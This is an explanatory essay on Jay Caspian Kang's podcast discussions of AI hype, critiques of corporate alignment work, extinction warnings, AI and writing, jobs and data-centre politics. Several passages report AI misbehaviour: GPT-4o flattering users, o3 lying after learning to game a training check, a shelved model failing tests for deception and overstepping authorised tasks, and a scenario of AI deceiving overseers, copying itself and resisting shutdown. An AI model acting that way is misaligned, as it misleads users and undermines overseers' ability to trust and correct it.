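# Jay Caspian Kang on AI Hype, Silicon Valley Culture and Public Anxiety

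## Kang's work and his early doubts about AI hype

Jay Caspian Kang is an American journalist, novelist and podcast host, and a staff writer at The New Yorker. His work is mostly about race and politics, but he regularly returns to artificial intelligence on his podcast, Time To Say Goodbye. This account is based on the podcast's published episode descriptions and other writers' discussions of Kang, not on recordings of the show or his New Yorker columns, which may well contain arguments that the descriptions lack. The descriptions typically list topics and sometimes give a verdict, but they include little of the reasoning, and "we" can mean both host and guest. Views are therefore attributed to Kang below only where a description includes him in them or another writer reports them.

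Born in Seoul in 1979, Kang grew up in Massachusetts and North Carolina and earned a master's degree in fine arts at Columbia University. He first drew wide notice in 2010 with an essay about his gambling addiction. His novel *The Dead Do Not Improve* (2012) is a comic murder mystery set in San Francisco, whose characters include dot-com workers. He was a founding editor of Grantland, ESPN's sports and pop-culture site, and edited Elements, The New Yorker's science and technology blog, from April to November 2014. He then moved to The New York Times Magazine, and from 2016 he reported for HBO's Vice News Tonight. In 2021 he became one of the first writers of the Times's subscriber-only opinion newsletters, and he later returned to The New Yorker. He started the podcast with E. Tammy Kim and Andrew B. Liu in the spring of 2020 to discuss the pandemic, Asian American life and left-wing politics.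 He lives in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco. Ben Recht, a professor of computer science and electrical engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, has appeared on the podcast more than once to discuss AI.

Some terms recur in these conversations. A hype cycle is a run of inflated promises, investment and press attention around a new technology, often followed by disappointment. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, is a program trained on a lot of text to predict and produce language. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, though people disagree over whose intentions should count. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Writers often contrast it with near-term effects, which people already experience or soon will, such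 as changes to jobs, writing, schooling and energy use.

### Chatbots and the memory of crypto

In 2022 Kang published an article about using GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that came before ChatGPT, to fix his novel. The writer Ben Mauk, who enjoyed the article, quotes Kang's finding that "it seems, at least for now, that GPT-3 can generate its own stories", but thinks it too generous. In Mauk's reading, Kang directed the model through a series of prompts and corrections, and it could not sustain a narrative for more than a few paragraphs. Mauk also counts Kang as a fellow sceptic about whether AI will ever produce creative work that thinking people want to spend time with.

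A similar mixture appears in Time To Say Goodbye's *What can't A.I. replace, with Ben Recht* (2023). The episode came out on 22 February, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and just after Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Kim was away reporting, so Kang talked to Recht alone. The episode description calls the two of them "skeptical but also kinda impressed". It lists the questions they asked but does not give their reasons for this view.

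They began with what AI is and how it differs from machine learning. "Artificial intelligence" is the older, looser term and covers almost any attempt to make a computer do something that seems to need thought. Machine learning is one approach, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by hand. They then asked what the technology behind ChatGPT is and what makes it special. In outline, engineers train the model by giving it a stretch of text, having it assign a probability to each possible next fragment of a word, and adjusting its internal numbers so that the fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. The engineers repeat this over an enormous amount of text. To write, the model picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again. Further training, partly on people's ratings of answers, turns the predictor into something that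 responds to requests.

That mechanism gives some reason to be both impressed and sceptical. Predicting likely text is a simple exercise, yet it produces surprisingly fluent answers on almost any subject. But it does not involve checking whether the text is correct, and the chatbots of early 2023 often produced false statements in a confident tone. These are the usual reasons for the two reactions, and Kang and Recht may have had others.

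The question most relevant to hype was whether this Silicon Valley hype cycle was any more believable than those for crypto, Web3 and the metaverse. Crypto promoters had promised money without banks. Web3 was a plan to rebuild the internet on blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency, with users owning parts of online services as tradable tokens. The metaverse was a shared virtual world whose promise led Facebook to rename itself Meta in 2021. By February 2023 all of these had disappointed, and FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, had gone bankrupt three months earlier.

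The comparison is an argument from track record. The industry had promised several times in a row to remake ordinary life and had not done it, so it is sensible for busy people who can't check the latest promise to discount it. But the track record is evidence about the promoters, and the conclusion would be the same whatever ChatGPT can do.

Molly White, a well-known critic of crypto, compares AI with blockchains by looking at the tools themselves. She feels that both do a poor job of much that people try with them, that neither can do what its creators claim it one day might, and that many of the things they do well may not be of much benefit. Her examples for blockchains are gambling on token prices and irreversible payments. This argument is better than the one from pedigree because a reader can check it task by task, though it can also go out of date.

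Much of the reading list for the 2023 episode is about how people talk about AI. It includes Ted Chiang on superintelligence and capitalism, Maciej Ceglowski on why people speak of AI as they do, and James Vincent on AI as a mirror, alongside a history of the field by Stephanie Dick. The hosts credit Ceglowski with arguing for better science fiction, and they asked whether it might be the remedy for bad opinions about AI. A good part of Kang and Recht's doubt seems to have been about the story around the chatbots rather than how well they worked.

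### Sora, water and electricity

A year later the show's tone was flatter. *AI is still a bit disappointing* (2024), whose title continues "but at least it uses a lot of energy", came out on 6 March and lasts nearly three hours. Recht returned for one part, and Karen Hao, a journalist who had covered AI for MIT Technology Review and The Atlantic, joined for another.

The conversation with Recht was about Sora, an OpenAI program that generates video from written instructions. OpenAI had announced it the month before, and the description notes that it existed only in trailer form. That is a fair reason for caution, since a company that shows only clips it has chosen leaves out the failures. The conversation also covered what might happen if Sora turned out to be good, although the show's expectation was "We don't think it'll be good. At least yet." The words "at least yet" make this hard to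 score as a forecast, because they are compatible with almost any later improvement.

Hao discussed the water and energy that AI might consume in the near future. Training a large model keeps thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and answering users' requests takes more power every day after that. The chips give off heat, and many data centres evaporate water to carry it away. The episode then turned to why everyone seems to want giant, cumbersome and expensive tools when smaller, more streamlined ones "might actually create something of use". The show's wording makes it fairly clear that the hosts preferred the smaller tools.

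The title combines the complaint that AI achieves little with the complaint that it uses a lot of electricity and water. If the first is right, those resources are wasted. Even if AI achieves a lot, it will use just as much, and people who live near data centres may still object, as many now do, but critics will have to weigh that use against a benefit. Evidence that the technology works would therefore undermine the title's joke but leave Hao's objection unanswered.

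### The doubts against the record of 2026

These episodes combine three separate claims: that AI companies oversell, that the technology is weak, and that earlier tech hype is a good guide to AI hype. A person can hold any of these claims without the others, and some have held up much better than others.

The charge of overselling has held up best. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard of the loudest predictions about AI, had settled five of its twelve entries by mid-August 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of the misses came from heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's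 forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The one correct forecast was of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which a Google DeepMind model reached in 2025. Five forecasts is a very small sample, and a list of the loudest predictions will include more than its share of wild ones.

Benjamin Todd (2026) found a milder result in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Company leaders were mostly the only group that was too optimistic, and only by a little. Someone who interpreted "in six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The two scorecards disagree less than they seem to, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss in the Ledger but nearly right in Todd's scoring. Kang and Recht therefore had reason to distrust the companies' dates,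 but much weaker reason to think that what the companies promised would not arrive.

Everyone else in Todd's comparison erred in the opposite direction. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, as did the general public. AI experts did better and were still too slow. Some of the figures:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
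| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
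| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more bullish than most on both tests. He has some stake in the conclusion, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people in every area) by 2030. He admits that one of his forecasts, for total revenue at the end of 2026, may prove too high. Even so, the misses in the table are too large to be explained by his choosing favorable examples.

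The claim that the technology is weak fails most plainly in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. By Todd's account, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. This was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions or can break down. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

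Kang's verdict, "a bit disappointing", was defensible in March 2024 as a description of the products people could then use. According to Todd, it was still unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began after 2024 would continue. But the verdict was badly wrong as a guide to what the technology would do within three years. AI's success in mathematics does not settle all of Kang's doubts, because people can check a proof line by line, and a machine that finds proofs may still write dull novels.

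The comparison with crypto also looks weaker now. The revenue in the table shows that customers pay more for AI than professional forecasters expected. Revenue alone is limited evidence, since crypto exchanges also made a good deal of money, much of it from the kind of gambling that White describes. The stronger evidence is that AI does difficult things that experts had thought were decades away, and nothing similar happened with Web3 or the metaverse. Todd's experience shows the risk of judging a claim by who else makes it. Many readers accused him of believing chief executives' hype in his March 2025 article, but progress turned out to be faster than the article projected.

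The comparison is partly right. Promoters of AI, like promoters of crypto, have promised to transform the economy, and Todd agrees that AI had not had a large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026. But most forecasters had not expected one by then, so its absence is weak evidence that AI will fail as the metaverse did.

The 2024 question about giant tools is now partly answered. Todd credits recent progress to pretraining (the long first round of learning from text), reinforcement learning (further training that rewards success at tasks), letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that lets them act as agents over many steps. All four kept working, and most of them use a great deal of computing power, so the companies wanted size because it brought better results. Whether smaller tools would have done most everyday jobs with a fraction of the electricity remains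 open, and forecasting scorecards do not test it.

Some doubters have since publicly withdrawn their doubts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) retracted his judgement, published a year earlier, that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He had suspected that the models were the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but he dropped that suspicion once they could solve important open problems in mathematics. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, which is a reason for some caution, but he states which belief he dropped and why.

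The descriptions that Time To Say Goodbye published between August 2025 and mid-May 2026 contain nothing comparable from Kang. The show returned to AI several times in those months, with Recht and Jessica Dai on what AI companies want, with Celine Nguyen and Leif Weatherby on reading and the fear of robots, and with the illustrator Molly Crabapple on AI's use of her drawings. By then, the descriptions mostly no longer mentioned whether the technology works. All of these episodes came out before the Navier–Stokes result, so they cannot include Kang's reaction to it.

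## Extinction warnings and the aims of AI companies

By the summer of 2025, Kang's podcast, Time To Say Goodbye, had mostly moved on from whether AI works to what the companies building it want. The 83-minute episode *Has AI Sold Out?* came out on 20 August 2025. Recht returned, this time with Jessica Dai, a PhD student in computer science at Berkeley and a cofounder of the online publication Reboot. They discussed AI culture and whether it would belong to "a bunch of frothy people on Twitter" or to companies like Microsoft, Meta and Google.

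The episode description calls an article that Dai wrote two years earlier "prescient". The article is almost certainly *The Artificiality of Alignment*, which argues that the companies' work on alignment is better suited to improving products than to preventing catastrophe. Dai thanks Recht for helping to shape it, so the two guests probably agreed on much. The word "prescient" is the best available evidence of Kang's own opinion, but it is weak evidence because the description is unsigned and Kang by then shared the show with Tyler Austin Harper, a literary scholar who teaches environmental studies at Bates College. Kang seems to have been sympathetic to Dai, but that one word does not show which steps of her argument he accepts or what he would add.

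### Dai's argument about alignment

The idea that AI has "sold out" implies that people in the field once had ideals, which Dai's account partly supports. Many theories of alignment first appeared on forums such as LessWrong, among people who feared that AI would wipe out humanity. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time), recommended technical work on alignment above every other career. But by 2023 alignment was also a selling point for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

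Dai's first premise is that revenue will always be at least one of the things that shape an AI company's technical decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to build very powerful AI safely, but they also have products that must win customers. She doesn't accuse the staff of greed, and thinks most of them are genuinely interested in the work, but she argues that an organisation's aims can differ from those of its employees. The premise is hard to dispute, and the sums have grown since she wrote, when Anthropic was raising hundreds of millions of dollars at a time. By September 2026, it was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

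Her next premise is that the companies have chosen a convenient version of the problem. In 2018 Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, introduced the term "intent alignment" for an AI trying to do what a given human wants. Engineers can make progress on that. But a perfectly aligned AI would also make a swindler more capable, and the definition does not settle whose wishes count when people want different things.

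Some people who are much more worried about extinction than Dai share this objection. In *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a 95% chance of alignment means the chance of doom is at least 5%. Even if every superintelligent system did what its owner meant, the systems would still compete for resources, and humans could lose out.

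Dai then describes the training. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text and have it write two answers to the same request. A person (for ChatGPT) or another AI (for Claude) picks the answer that is more helpful, harmless and honest. A second program, called a preference model, learns from many such choices to predict which answer would be picked. The engineers then adjust the original model so that the preference model scores its answers higher. Dai remarks that focus groups did much the same thing for product designers long before.

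Dai sees two problems with this. One is that a rough average of what people like is good enough for a chatbot but handles serious disagreement about values poorly. She cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The other problem is that the training rewards answers that sound good. When Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both described a shy, studious "Mei" who chafed at her parents' expectations. Neither used a slur, but both reproduced a stereotype. Two prompts are only an anecdote, though they illustrate the problem well enough. If training can teach a model to sound unprejudiced without making it so, it might also teach a model to sound trustworthy when it isn't.

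Dai concludes that selling a chatbot and preventing extinction are different problems, and she finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the main alignment methods are so good for products. She does not want the companies to stop this research, and she allows that they might solve both problems.

The appeal to coincidence is the weakest step in Dai's argument. A technique that improves a product can also work as a safety measure, just as good brakes help sell cars and make them safer. To make her case, she needs examples in which safety and sales conflict.

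### When safety and sales conflict

Mowshowitz points to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered its users to an absurd degree. Many of them became so attached to it that a loud group still demands its return, and Mowshowitz concludes that the market does not punish misalignment. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, the AI safety researcher known as Davidad argues the opposite, that misaligned products don't sell and so economic pressure now favours alignment. Both discuss o3, an OpenAI model notorious for lying. Davidad blames its lies on training that rewarded answers for passing a check, which the model learned to game.

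The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because customers punish only some failures. A business will drop a model that ruins its work, but a lonely person may well prefer one that flatters, and nobody can complain about a deception they haven't noticed. GPT-4o is good evidence for Dai's worry because it did badly on honesty but pleased its users.

OpenAI's treatment of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is harder for Dai to explain. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the model's planned October release after it fell short in alignment tests. If alignment work existed only to support products, it would be odd for it to stop one. Dai could reply that the Journal's report mentioned deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, faults that businesses don't want in an agent either. The decision shows that OpenAI will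 sometimes give up a launch date because of alignment tests. It would be stronger evidence against her view if OpenAI held back a model that failed the tests in ways its customers enjoyed, as GPT-4o's users enjoyed the flattery.

### The appeal of extinction talk

Dai also offers an explanation for why extinction talk is popular with people who sell AI. She calls it "critihype", meaning criticism that inflates the thing it criticises. Saying that AI might kill everyone implies that it is extraordinarily capable, and people who believe that may be more willing to let it make important decisions. On this view, the warnings help create the conditions for the catastrophes they describe, most of which require people to have already handed such decisions to AI, for example by giving it control over power grids or computing resources.

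Dai is right that how much people delegate to AI matters as much as how clever it is, and that societies can still influence that choice. But she provides no evidence that reading about extinction makes anyone more eager to rely on AI, and it seems at least as likely to put them off. Her "if" has also become less reassuring since 2023, because companies now sell AI agents that act over many steps with little supervision, so much of the handing over has already happened.

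Harper's explanation is historical. Kang first discussed the subject with him on Time To Say Goodbye, in *Extinction Talk and All That College Stuff with Tyler Austin Harper* (2023), before Harper became co-host. They spent about 27 minutes on extinction literature, and their topics included the books that tech moguls read and the dangers of science fiction. The episode's description does not mention AI, so it is poor evidence of what Kang thought about AI risk. Harper made his own position clear in a New York Times essay six weeks later.

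*The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) describes extinction panics as "elite panics", which powerful people stir up when social change threatens their position. Its main comparison is with the 1920s. Winston Churchill published an essay called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" in 1924, and H.G. Wells and the biologist J.B.S. Haldane were similarly gloomy. People also feared machines. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots exterminate humanity. When the play opened in Tokyo in 1923, it alarmed the Japanese biology professor Makoto Nishimura so much that he set out to build kinder robots.

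Harper thinks such panics do harm because people learn from them that humanity is too selfish and violent to save itself, which gives them a good excuse to do nothing. He still counts AI among the existential risks, and he wants governments to treat these as urgent public priorities and stop leaving them to billionaires. He also points out that countries signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, less than a year after Churchill's warning.

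The history is less reassuring than it might seem. Harper observes that nearly every generation has expected to be the last and that the species has survived, but only survivors can make that observation. They would find a record of false alarms whether the danger had been small or they had been lucky. Some warnings from the 1920s were also right about the weapon, though so far wrong about extinction. Churchill imagined a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a township, and 21 years later the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities.

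Harper has kept up an interest in apocalypse while co-hosting Time To Say Goodbye with Kang. A December 2025 episode about religion, with the writer Matthew Sitman, covered "Tyler's theory about whether AI was the antichrist".

### Whether the warnings are marketing

The suspicion that extinction warnings are really advertising intensified in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and drew more than 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of that within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios reported that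 many people saw this as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing before the company's stock-market listing.

The charge that extinction warnings are marketing can mean that the warnings help AI companies, that the people giving them are insincere, or that the danger isn't real. The first claim doesn't establish either of the others, though people often infer them from it.

The warnings plausibly help the companies. They make the product sound powerful, which may attract investors. Dai adds that companies that help write the rules can bend them in their own favour. She also says that when extinction is at stake, almost any safety research looks worth applauding, however misdirected. The cynical reading, she says, is that the international policy tour by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was an advertisement for AI.

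But the warnings also have drawbacks for the companies. Axios compares them to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would be bad for a company that wants to build it. The companies also don't seem to need fear to find customers. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described in March how people had dropped the subject and started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Even so, the companies' revenue exceeded the superforecasters' predictions.

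People in the industry have also argued the other side. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a focus on extinction may keep society from dealing with the harm AI does today. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which has an obvious interest in calming people down. If a company's interest were enough to discredit a warning, it would also discredit this reassurance.

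People can sincerely believe things that benefit them, so what individuals have done is a better test of their sincerity than whether they stand to gain. Coxon left Anthropic weeks before its listing, which makes a marketing motive unlikely. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, quit his job at Google to warn about AI. Hubinger still works for Anthropic, but admitting that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence would be an unusual way to promote it. Prominent researchers had also been giving similar warnings for years before the listing.

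The evidence is weaker for chief executives. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Both are still building AI. They may sincerely think that someone will build it anyway and that it had better be them, though this is also a very convenient belief for a company to hold. OpenAI has made a version of this argument, saying that superintelligence would be difficult to stop and that "we have to get it right".

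Whether the danger is real depends on what AI systems can do and whether people can control them. Companies can profit from fear of a real danger, as insurers do with fire, so a profit motive doesn't settle the question. Neither does sincerity, as Harper's examples from the 1920s show. The percentages are also weak evidence, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, and Axios notes that inside a lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

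The better argument for taking the danger seriously is that a system acting on its own could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down, and that AI that improves AI could advance faster than people can follow. Axios reports large gains over the previous year in the abilities these scenarios require: autonomy, cyber capability and speeding up AI research. A system with these abilities will not necessarily use them against people, but the scenarios are much harder to dismiss as science fiction than they were in 2023.

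If Dai's criticism of alignment is correct, and companies are mostly teaching their models to sound safe while making them more powerful, the people who fear losing control have a stronger case. Christiano, whose definition Dai found too convenient, does not think the problem is solved. He joined OpenAI's board in the week of the uproar, and wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment.

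It is less clear that extinction talk distracts from present harms. Dai's examples suggest that the two concerns overlap. In criminal justice, algorithms might reduce the jail population without changing racial disparities. In health care, much depends on how a hospital organises its doctors' use of AI. She argues that such cases matter greatly to the people involved and help to show when it is wise to hand decisions to a machine, which anyone worried about extinction needs to know.

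Public opinion does not settle the question either. According to Axios, Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream worry. That would fit the theory that the two kinds of concern compete for attention, since everyday complaints grew while extinction was out of the news. It would also fit the simpler explanation that people were reacting to their bills.

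## Writing, graduate jobs and data centres

Between December 2025 and May 2026, Kang's podcast mostly approached AI through everyday complaints rather than the risk of extinction. Guests discussed reading, illustration and data centres. Another guest talked about angry graduates, although that conversation may not have touched on AI. People with these complaints could be objecting to the technology, to the companies that sell it, or to problems that predate both, so a fairer contract or a lower electricity bill would satisfy only some of them.

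### AI prose and the writers who refuse it

The best evidence of what Kang thinks about AI prose is still his 2022 article about trying to fix his novel with GPT-3. At the end, a machine-learning expert suggests that the model could produce "the generic average of a murder mystery". Mauk, in *a simple question about ai and art*, doubts even this, expecting that the model couldn't make the clues fit the solution or the murder make sense, as a detective story requires. Mauk admits that this is mostly a hunch and to having barely used the tools.

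Mauk's claims about what researchers have tested are better supported. In a 2025 study that Mauk describes, researchers asked ChatGPT and expert writers to imitate authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang in passages of up to 450 words. Creative-writing students and ordinary readers both strongly preferred the human versions. But when the researchers trained the model further on an author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author for training and running it, both groups preferred the AI versions. Mauk replies that people don't go to bookshops to buy single paragraphs.

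That is fair, but the study is still evidence against part of the doubt Mauk and Kang share about AI's creative work, because students who had chosen to study writing liked page-length samples of it. Whether AI can hold a story together for 300 pages is a separate question. AI agents now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2022, so difficulty staying coherent at length is less likely to be a permanent limit. But those tasks are mostly in software, where it is much easier to check whether the result works.

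*Large Language Muddle* (2025), by the editors of the literary magazine n+1 and later republished by Truthdig, focuses more on how writers have reacted. It attacks what the editors call the "AI-and-I essay". By their count, The New Yorker ran more than a dozen of these between April and July 2025. They criticise Hua Hsu, Joshua Rothman and several others by name, but do not mention Kang. In their account, each writer gathers alarming figures about students who cheat, tries a chatbot, finds that it does some chore surprisingly well and decides that a new age has arrived. The editors ask "Are our worst qualities the best we can do?" in response to the essays' conclusion that what remains for people is their capacity to doubt and fail.

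Leif Weatherby, a guest on Kang's show that December, calls this habit of defining people by what machines can't yet do "remainder humanism". It is a poor defence, because machines keep becoming able to do more. The episode's description does not include Kang's own view.

n+1's alternative is to refuse. The editors want publishers to reject AI text and teachers to go back to in-class essays and one-on-one tutoring. They also want people to feel ashamed of using AI. Their model is the contract that Hollywood's screenwriters won after their 2023 strike, under which studios can't replace writers with AI or require them to use it.

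Much of this anger predates chatbots. n+1's editors point out that freelance writers and part-time lecturers were struggling with falling web traffic, stagnant book sales and shrinking humanities departments before ChatGPT appeared. Some of the anger is at the companies, which trained their models on writers' work and now sell the result. Kang's show made the same complaint in March 2026, when its description of the Molly Crabapple episode accused AI of "stealing her illustrations for years". Payment and consent would address much of that complaint but would not satisfy n+1's editors, who regard literature made by machines as fake.

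The case for refusal is weakest where it depends on AI performing poorly. The editors wrote in September 2025 that progress was already slowing and would stall, but it sped up. Objections to who owns AI and who gets paid can still hold, but the claim that AI is "the weak, narrow, crude machine" is now harder to defend. Refusal also requires readers to tell human work from machine work, which the editors concede will get harder as the systems keep improving.

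Some writers also say that AI helps them write. The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free* is by a novelist with seven published books who got stuck on another in 2017. Writing had stopped feeling like experimenting, and AI made it fun again. This is only one person's experience, but it is hard for n+1 to answer, because a rule of shaming all use of AI would apply to a novelist who uses it to get unstuck, and presumably would have applied to Kang's experiment with GPT-3.

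### Angry graduates and AI layoffs

On 15 April 2026, Time To Say Goodbye released "The Rage of the Downwardly Mobile College Graduate", with Noam Scheiber, who has reported on workers for The New York Times for over a decade. The title does not mention AI, and it is not clear whether Kang and Scheiber discussed it. Scheiber had a new book, *Mutiny*, to discuss, and its argument does not depend on AI.

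In *From Campus to Crisis*, Scheiber describes a growing number of graduates who feel betrayed by the promise that college would bring security and a better life. Chicago Booth's *Is the College Promise Broken?*, the notes to a podcast interview with Scheiber, describes graduates who expected to enter corporate management but end up in low-paid service jobs with heavy debts, and says this broken promise pushes them into activism at work.

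Vox's *The myth of the downwardly mobile college graduate* agrees that graduates are moving left but denies that economic desperation is the cause. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since people can feel cheated without being poor. But if Vox is right, job losses, whatever their cause, do not explain much of the anger.

The best-known figure on AI and lost jobs comes from Goldman Sachs, which counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). That averages about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, so even if every job in the count was American, the layoffs attributed to AI would be around 0.3% of the total.

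The count is based on the reasons companies give for layoffs, which can overstate or understate AI's role. A company that hired too many people in 2021 may tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, while one that fears bad publicity may not mention AI when it should. The count also misses work lost without a layoff, such as when an employer doesn't replace someone who leaves or an illustrator's commissions stop coming. The true number of jobs lost to AI could therefore be higher or lower than 208,000. Even a rise in the count might only mean that companies were using AI as an excuse more often.

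The gap is widest for new graduates, because a count of layoffs leaves out people who never got a first job. The count also doesn't separate workers with degrees from those without. A better test would compare the hiring of recent graduates before and after chatbots arrived, in occupations where AI can do much of the work and in those where it can't.

Goldman does see AI weighing on marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech, where many graduates look for their first jobs. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, which is more than all the layoffs in the count. Those jobs help the economy as a whole, but they do little for a marketing graduate, and many will end when the buildings are finished.

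Most of the graduates' grievance therefore seems to predate AI, but they can still reasonably worry about AI. Someone choosing a degree in 2026 has to guess what employers will want in 2030. The forecasters in Todd's comparison mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve, so a small effect on jobs so far is only weak evidence that the effect will stay small over the next four years.

### The fight over data centres

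Kang's podcast came closest to a political programme when it discussed data centres, although the programme was a guest's. In *The Big Data Center in the Sky*, released on 6 May 2026, Kang and Harper talked to Aaron Regunberg, a progressive organiser and former Rhode Island state representative. According to its description, the episode covered "the politics of physical space" and an argument among writers in the socialist magazine Jacobin over whether to harness AI or block it "from taking over everything". That last phrase suggests some sympathy with people who are alarmed, but the description doesn't show whether Kang took a side.

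Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) sets out Regunberg's side of the argument. It describes suburban homeowners in Missouri, conservative farmers in Michigan and teenagers in Georgia opposing local projects, and Regunberg sees in them the broad working-class coalition that the left has always wanted. Their immediate demand is a moratorium on new data centres, which Regunberg treats as leverage. AI companies can ignore criticism, but they can't train or run models without land, electricity and permits, so a public that can withhold those things can ask for a say over AI in return.

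In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause construction of AI data centres nationwide until national safeguards were in place for workers, consumers and the environment (Daly 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). At least twelve states considered their own moratoriums. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it.

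Holly Buck argues against a moratorium in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026). Buck also wants democratic control of AI, but thinks a moratorium would probably worsen the concentration of wealth that its supporters want to stop. If nobody can build new data centres, computing power could become scarcer and more expensive. That would benefit the companies that already own a lot of it, while universities, small firms and poorer countries would pay more.

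Regunberg could reply that a temporary halt is worthwhile if it wins lasting public control. That depends on who imposes it. One town that refuses a data centre has very little bargaining power, because the developer can try the next town, which then collects the taxes. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has tried bargaining without a halt. According to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026), Shapiro's standards set terms developers must meet to get faster permits and tax incentives. The state House voted for them in June, but the Senate did not act.

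### What the midterm voters rejected

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) tracked 47 local measures that voters in ten states decided on 3 November, six months after the episode. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, typically with about 77% of the vote. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters overturned all four rezonings by about 80%, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 430 people voted and a measure on extra reviews for large industrial projects was defeated. The measure did not use the words "data center", so its defeat is little evidence that voters favoured them.

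These places are not a fair sample of the country. Mahoney (2026) found in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so opponents had already organised there. Only about 260,000 people voted on the measures. National polling also shows opposition, but by a smaller margin. Spotlight PA (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which some 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans.

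It is harder to say what people were voting against. Lundry argues that the election was about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part voters could see. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats the local fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*, cites a national poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. The poll combined the two, so it can't show which of them people were voting against.

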